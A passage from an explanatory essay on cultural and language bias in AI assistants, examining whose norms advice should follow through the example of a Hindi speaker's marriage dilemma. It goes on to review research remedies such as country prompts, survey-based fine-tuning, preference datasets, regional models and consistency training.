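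The right fine-tuning can help. Sarvam-M and Magistral come from the same Mistral model, but Sarvam-M, which an Indian company adapted for Indian users, was stronger in Hindi. The larger version of Cohere's Aya also had smaller gaps between languages than the smaller one. None of the five models was among the largest of its time, so the gaps in leading assistants may be narrower.

Jain and Chopra also report that the answers' cultural context followed the language of the question, even after translation into English, and that this affected quality. The first claim is plausible, though the judge had to assign every answer to one of six cultures, with no neutral option. The second is less certain, because a model that writes poor Swahili may give a worse answer whatever cultural context it uses. The study did not follow anyone who acted on the answers, but a person who gets poor health advice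 in Swahili has good reason to complain. Respect for Swahili speakers' culture does not justify giving them worse advice.

### What should a good assistant do?

When answers differ in content, not just quality, people disagree about what an assistant should aim for. Suppose Asha, who is 27, writes in Hindi that her father refuses to accept the man she wants to marry, and asks what to do.

One view is that she should get the same answer as anyone else. The assistant would tell her that the decision is hers, suggest how to raise the subject calmly, and explain where to find help if her father threatens her. The appeal of this view is fairness, since nobody gets a worse answer because of the language they write in. A developer can check this by translating the answers and comparing them. Jain and Chopra's principle that language should not put users at a disadvantage supports this view, although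 answers can be equally good without being identical.

But someone has to write the common answer, and it may suit some people much better than others. "The decision is yours" is easy advice to follow for a woman with her own flat and salary. If Asha and her husband would depend on her parents for money or childcare, an answer that treats a break with her father as a minor loss gets her situation wrong.

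On another view, the assistant should follow the norms of the people who speak the user's language. It might then suggest that Asha ask an aunt whom her father respects to speak to him first. The best argument for this view is that advice has to work among the people she lives with. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) calls ignoring the role of culture in language a form of "epistemic laziness". In a questionnaire for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), users expressed a strong need for models that fit their cultural values.

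People may not choose what they say they need. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), readers consistently preferred AI-written morals for stories to human-written ones, whichever culture the human moral came from. How well the moral fitted the story affected their choices more than their own culture did. This may not hold for much more serious choices, such as choosing a husband.

It is also unclear whose norms the assistant should follow. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that people tend to associate French with France, although it is also spoken in Senegal. Opinion is divided within countries too. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. They chose between answers that differed along the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. Most preferences clustered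 around the middle of the map, but in every country a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four corners. An answer that followed the Indian average would therefore suit many Indians badly.

The view is weakest when the person asking is at odds with local norms. Suppose Asha's father objects because her partner is from a lower caste, or is a woman. If most people around her agree with him, an assistant that follows their norms has to take his side. Siri's hostile Russian replies about gay marriage in 2015 may well have matched the opinions of many Russians, but they did not help Alex.

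A third view would have the assistant follow Asha's own wishes. The assistant would ask whether she most wants to marry soon, keep the peace at home or win her father over, and then help her do that. This approach fits the evidence of disagreement within countries, and it recognises that the marriage is hers. *Whose Norms?* (2026) also treats personal wishes and social expectations separately, asking 200 people in five countries both what they would choose in various situations and what others would expect of them.

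Many people won't say what they want, and someone who is upset may not welcome a list of questions. Guessing instead from her language or name risks stereotyping her. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that her wishes may also shift during the conversation. A more serious problem is that her father can use the assistant too. If he asks how to make his daughter give this man up, an assistant that just does what the user wants will help him pressure her.

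Following the individual's wishes still seems the best starting point for personal advice, because the assistant can't learn what Asha cares about from a universal answer or a national average. But this approach needs limits that don't depend on what the user wants and are the same in every language. Within those limits, local knowledge is useful as information. The assistant can tell Asha that an aunt might help without telling her that she ought to obey.

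### Which differences matter

Differences of tone are the least worrying. If the assistant is warmer to Asha in Hindi than it would be in English, that may simply be good manners, and none of the studies shows that a warmer or more formal reply harmed anyone. Warmth becomes a problem when it replaces content. If Asha plans to marry in secret, and the assistant praises the plan when she writes in Hindi but points out its risks when she writes in English, she learns less from the Hindi reply. Models' greater tendency to agree in Arabic is a concern for the same reason.

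An assistant should give the same facts in every language, but the correct answer often depends on the user's country. For example, whether a parent can prevent a marriage depends on where the couple marry. If Asha lives in Birmingham, she needs English law explained in Hindi, and an assistant that assumes she is in India may mislead her. Factual errors are the best-documented disadvantage for speakers of smaller languages, and the small Llama model's poor answers about Ethiopia in Amharic are one example.

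Safety advice should vary even less with language. If Asha mentions that her father has threatened to lock her up, the assistant should take the threat equally seriously in every language and direct her to a service that operates where she lives. In Baluta's small test, Claude failed to name a helpline in most of the languages. This could matter a great deal to someone in danger, but nobody has shown that anyone went without help as a result.

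The three views conflict most directly over respect for rights. Suggesting that Asha involve her aunt leaves her free to refuse her father's wishes, while telling her that a daughter must obey does not. Whether an assistant should ever tell her to obey is a moral question that no survey can settle. Asha is herself a Hindi speaker and asked the question, which weakens the objection a defender of local norms might raise, that refusing to say this imposes foreign values on Hindi speakers.

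## Attempts to correct the bias

Researchers have built remedies without first settling whether an assistant should follow common norms, local norms or the individual user's wishes. Most researchers consider a remedy successful if it brings a model's answers closer to a country's survey results, but a model that passes this test could still give a user bad advice.

### Putting the country in the prompt

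The easiest remedy is to change the request rather than the model. Naming a country in the request usually moves a model's survey answers closer to those of that country, but the effect is much larger for some countries than for others. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested this with six countries on eight models and found that the answers of seven models matched better overall. The answers for the United States still matched best by far, and those for France were worse than expected.

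Labels may also help less outside English. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, labels for the United States and China reduced the models' total distance from the two countries' survey answers by 18.7% with English prompts, but by only 4.9% with Chinese prompts. Most of the reduction in English came from the label for China. That label may add less to a Chinese prompt because the language already suggests the country. GPT-4.1's answers to Chinese prompts, for example, were already close to Chinese survey answers.

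Besides naming a nationality, a prompt can include evidence of what people in that country think. *Self-Alignment* (2024) turns the World Values Survey into 237 questions with two possible answers each, and puts a country's answers to some of them in the prompt as examples. Before a question about divorce, the prompt might show that most people in the country consider religion important.

The wording of prompts meant to correct cultural bias matters a great deal. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to refine prompts automatically, but some models' answers still matched some countries poorly. The tests used only short answers in English, so they can't show whether a better prompt would improve a long reply in Hindi.

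Someone also has to specify the country. A company could add it automatically from the user's location, but that would treat a Pakistani in Oslo as a Norwegian.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) tried to build cultural opinions into the model itself. They chose 50 questions from the World Values Survey and looked up the usual answers in nine cultures, which they defined by language. For example, the model for English learned to disagree that men make better political leaders than women, while the model for Arabic learned to agree strongly. The Arabic answers were averaged from those of Jordan and Iraq.

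Fifty examples are too few for fine-tuning, so GPT-4 rephrased each question and replaced some words with synonyms, while the answer stayed the same. A program compared the embeddings of the original and rewritten questions and discarded any rewrite if their cosine similarity was below 0.8. This filter was not strict enough to catch every change in meaning. In one of the paper's own examples, the goal of making one's parents proud became "to bring vanity to my parents". Fifty people who compared original and rewritten questions nonetheless rated their similarity at 4.6 out of 5.

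Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 this way cost about $6 per culture. The resulting models beat the original by 8.1% on average, but nearly all the tests involved classifying texts, for example as offensive, hateful or spam. Such tests provide little evidence of what advice a model would give, and spam has little to do with values. There was no clear gain in Korean. A single model trained on all nine cultures gained only about half as much as the separate models, and Li and colleagues suggest that the cultures' data interfered with one another.

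Another test used 65 open-ended questions, with Google's Gemini Pro as the judge. The Korean model did best, winning 40 more comparisons with GPT-3.5 than it lost. The fine-tuned models gave direct opinions where GPT-3.5 tended to stay neutral, so the judge may have rewarded decisiveness.

#### What a retest found

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the approach on smaller models that anyone can download. For each of ten cultures, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that changes a model's behaviour while its original numbers stay fixed. They then tested each adapter on examples of offensive language from all ten cultures.

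If an adapter has learned something specific to Korea, it should beat the other nine on the Korean test. The researchers measured this with

distinctiveness = (1/*n*) Σ (own adapter's score / best adapter's score)

where the sum covers the *n* cultures. If the Korean adapter scores 36 on the Korean test and the Greek adapter has the top score of 45, Korea contributes 36/45, or 0.8. A total of 1 would mean that every culture's own adapter was the best for it. Llama 3.1 scored 0.76 after training on survey answers alone.

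Training on the survey data also seems to have taught the models more about following instructions than about culture, as Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude. The chat version of Llama 3.1 gave unusable answers 21.2% of the time before training and 10.8% afterwards, but its average score on the offensive-language tests fell from 30.0 to 28.0. Its score on a test of general knowledge also fell, from 45.4 to 42.8. The version without chat training also gave fewer unusable answers, but its offensive-language score rose from 23.8 to 27.2. Better instruction-following may not explain the gains in *CultureLLM*, since GPT-3.5 already followed instructions fairly well.

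Adding short scenarios about local etiquette to the survey raised distinctiveness from 0.76 to 0.89 for Llama and by 0.02 for each of two other models. But adding Wikipedia articles as well brought Llama back to 0.76 and left the other two below their scores with the survey alone.

#### Moving the bias from one country to another

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested how correcting a model for one group affects other groups. They divided survey respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They told each model, 100 times per group, to answer as a member of that group and rate the importance of God from 1 to 10.

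The researchers measured the distance between a model's answers and people's answers as the average number of points the model's would have to move along the scale to match, divided by the maximum of 9. When the Polish model Bielik answered as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it chose 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of real men in that group chose 10. The distance was 0.365, or about 3.3 points on the scale.

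Bielik's five worst groups were all American, and Qwen3, a small Chinese model, had five worst groups that were all Chinese. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its five worst groups' most common answers to about 200 questions unrelated to religion. Fine-tuning took less than 15 minutes per model. The table shows the change in average distance, so a negative figure is an improvement.

| Groups | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen3, trained on Chinese answers |
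|---|---|---|
| The five target groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |

Bielik improved for the Americans it was trained on but became much worse for Chinese people. Its five worst groups were now all older Chinese people, probably because training raised its ratings for everybody. Americans and Slovaks rate the importance of God at 6.7 and 6.4 on average, so higher ratings were closer to their answers, but the Chinese average is 2.8. Czolgowski and Iyasele think Bielik learned how Americans answer surveys in general. If so, it also applied this pattern to people from other countries, although every prompt named the country.

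Qwen3 got worse even for its target groups, perhaps because it is a much smaller model. Neither model changed significantly on average across the groups outside the target, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the harm to Chinese users. All of these results come from one question on which China differs greatly from the other two countries, so the damage might be smaller on other subjects.

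### Asking people which answer they prefer

Survey answers don't show what kind of reply someone wants from a chatbot. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models in late 2023. Participants chose their own subjects, often controversial ones, rated up to four replies to their first message, and continued with the model they liked best. This produced 8,011 conversations, each linked to a profile of the participant.

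The participants all spoke English and, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, were disproportionately White, Western and educated. They largely agreed that a model should be factual and fluent, but differed widely on how important it was that a model share their values, which they rated 54 out of 100 on average.

Meta's researchers then found that the replies users choose between often leave out values that some of them prefer. If a bereaved person asks for comfort and all four replies are secular, users who would prefer one that draws on their faith can't choose it, and the model can't learn that anyone wanted it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that when a model wrote four separate replies to an everyday request, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. A 4% chance for each reply would produce that figure, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is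 about 0.15.

Making a model choose its words more randomly didn't reliably help. Having one model write all four replies at once, with an instruction to "represent diverse values", worked much better and raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60%. The researchers then fine-tuned models to favour particular values, such as traditional ones. Models fine-tuned with ordinary replies expressed the chosen values barely more than the original models did, but those fine-tuned with the deliberately varied replies expressed them more than the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons.

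GPT-4o both made the choices in those fine-tuning experiments and judged the results, so the experiments show that a model can learn other values, but not that users were happier with it. A model's idea of a "traditional" reply may also be a caricature. People chose between the replies in Community Alignment, the dataset that Meta released afterwards. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM.

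### Models built for a country or region

Several countries have built their own models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre. Singapore has SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia, the United Arab Emirates has Jais for Arabic, and a project led from Chile has produced Latam-GPT. It is unclear whether these models reflect local norms or only write the language better.

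*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six Indian models, including Sarvam-M, with six models built for worldwide use. When the Indian models answered in English with no country named, all six were farther from India on the Inglehart-Welzel map of cultural values than the United States was.

They also took 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans clearly disagree, and calculated

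lean = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) / (1 − similarity of India to the US)

Sarvam-M's average score was −0.22. A model would get this score if its similarity was 0.50 to Indians and 0.61 to Americans on a question where the two populations have a similarity of 0.50 (−0.11 / 0.50). The lowest possible score, −1, would mean that a model's answers were identical to Americans'. No model leaned significantly towards India. For example, 30% of Indians called military rule a very good way to govern and 17% called it a very bad one. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, which is further from Indian opinion than the American figure of 63%.

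Matching Indian opinion is not always a good goal for a model, and many people would be glad that Sarvam-M rejects military rule. But that doesn't justify getting facts about Indian customs wrong, and the researchers tested these with 46 multiple-choice questions. Four of the Indian models are international models with extra training, so comparing them with the originals can show the effect of that training.

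| Original model | Indian model made from it | Original's accuracy on India | Indian model's accuracy on India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Gajendra | 57% | 45% |
| Llama 2 | Airavata | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma | Aryabhatta | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral 3.1 | Sarvam-M | 81% | 79% |

Only Aryabhatta improved, but its accuracy on American customs fell from 82% to 74%. Asking the questions in Hindi didn't help much. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of text by Indians about Indian life, particularly in pretraining. They also had 115 Indians write short essays, some with suggestions from GPT-4o and some with suggestions from Sarvam-M, and report that both models made the writing more Western or more exotic.

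Jain and Chopra found that Sarvam-M writes better Hindi than Magistral, a model with the same origin. Sarvam-M's training therefore seems to have improved its Hindi but not its match with Indian opinion or customs. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) makes the same distinction for Arabic, calling fluency and cultural alignment "distinct capabilities". In Europe, Bielik matched Slovaks better than Google's Gemma 3 did on the question about God. This is mild evidence for a regional advantage, though Slovaks were only a stand-in for Poles. Qwen3 matched Chinese people worse than either Bielik or Gemma 3 did.

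These are mostly small models adapted from existing ones, so the Indian results don't rule out that a model trained from the start on mostly local text might do better.

Global companies have also begun to test for local knowledge. In November 2025, OpenAI released IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions about subjects such as food, literature and religion, in 12 languages used in India. OpenAI wrote them with 261 experts. The questions differ from language to language, so the scores can't show whether a model does better in Tamil than in Hindi. IndQA also tests knowledge and reasoning, not values, so a model could get full marks and still give an Indian user the same advice it would give an American.

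### Labelling the training text

Cultural material may become scarcer as training proceeds. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a model to label cultural content in 5.6 million examples from public datasets. They found it in 65% of the web pages for pretraining, 12% of one large fine-tuning set and under 1% of a set for teaching reasoning, which was mostly mathematics. The drop is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the model was given whole web pages but only the prompts from the later sets, and longer texts are more likely to include a cultural reference.

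More text in a language doesn't help all of its speakers equally. Of the cultural pages in Portuguese that referred to a place, 74% were about Brazil and 11% about Portugal.

The team tried two remedies on small versions of Cohere's Tiny Aya. The first was further fine-tuning on only the 15% of a dataset that dealt with culture. This raised accuracy on an etiquette test by 0.2 points and lowered accuracy in mathematics by 5 points.

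The second kept the whole dataset and labeled each example by cultural content, place, subject, task and language. The labels appeared after the prompt and again before the answer. Half of the prompts had no labels, so that the model would learn to supply them itself. Compared with training on the same data without labels, accuracy on etiquette rose by 8 points, to 73.4%, and accuracy on mathematics didn't fall. The score on a test of everyday local knowledge fell by 1 point. Sahu and colleagues added all the labels at once, so the subject or task labels may have contributed as much to the gain as the cultural ones.

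### Training a model on its own steadiest answers

Soegeng and colleagues developed their 2026 method for models that can answer a question about a country in one language but not in another. The method doesn't need human labels or a stronger model.

Llama 3.1 first writes questions about a country's customs, and Google Translate puts each one into the main local language. The model then answers several times in English and several times in the local language. A second program turns the answers into embeddings and measures how similar they are within each language:

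*C* = average of cos(*a*, *b*) over all pairs of answers *a* and *b*

If three English answers to a question have similarities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, *C* is 0.85 for English. If three Amharic answers to the same question have similarities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, *C* is 0.60 for Amharic. The method treats English as the more reliable language for that question and picks the English answer most similar to the others. It then translates that answer into Amharic and uses the translation as the correct answer.

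The model compares one of its own Amharic answers with the supposedly correct version and writes a critique. It then trains on the question, first answer, critique and corrected answer in sequence. Where the model's answers are more consistent in the local language than in English, the method uses them to correct the English answers instead.

The paper's title refers to consensus, but the method imposes one language's answer on the other instead of finding an answer that both share.

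The average score on questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions rose from 53.6% to 58.9% with English prompts, but hardly changed with local-language prompts (45.7% to 45.9%). Spain's score rose 9 points, but China's fell 4, and those of Northern Nigeria, Assam and Ethiopia fell about 3 each. The researchers blame a lack of training examples for the losses in the smaller languages. Assam had only one of the 5,007 examples. China had 883, so scarcity doesn't explain its loss.

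Picking the steadiest answer accounted for only part of the gain. When the researchers picked an answer at random, the English score still rose to 55.9%, and the local score was no worse. The critiques probably contributed to the gain. The full method also lowered scores on two general tests by about 1 point each.

A consistent answer can be wrong. If a model's English answers always describe Japanese pumpkins as orange, while its Japanese answers vary between orange and green, the method will train it to answer orange in Japanese. The method will tend to favour whichever language the model has learned best, which is often English.

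The method could also remove differences in values that should stay. If a model consistently advises in English that grown children should live where they like, but less consistently advises in Korean that they should consult their parents, training would replace the Korean advice with the English. Neither answer is a factual error. Soegeng and colleagues trained only on questions about customs and did not test values, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

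### Which problem each remedy addresses

Training a model on its most consistent answer directly reduces differences between its answers in different languages. Users need that consistency when a question has one correct answer, such as how Ethiopians celebrate the new year. The same training would reduce differences in advice or opinion by making the model's responses more uniform.

Meta's varied replies address uniformity by letting a model learn values it seldom expresses by default, but they don't determine who should get which reply. If a developer used the Hindi comparisons only to train the model's Hindi answers, Asha would get different advice in Hindi and English, and she might not know why.

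Separate models or adapters for each culture involve the same tradeoff. They can widen the range of values available, but a bilingual user may then find different values in each language, like someone comparing Google Assistant with Alisa in 2017. One clear use of regional models is to improve poor writing in a neglected language. This removes an unwanted difference between languages and needn't change the values a model expresses.

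A country label could in principle help with both problems, because a user can name India in either Hindi or English. In the audit of personal dilemmas, average advice differed little between languages when the prompt named the country, though individual models still varied. But the label encourages stereotyping, and it does not help users who disagree with most people in their country.

A developer needs to decide which differences to keep before it can choose sensibly among these remedies. Anthropic has not yet decided this for Claude.
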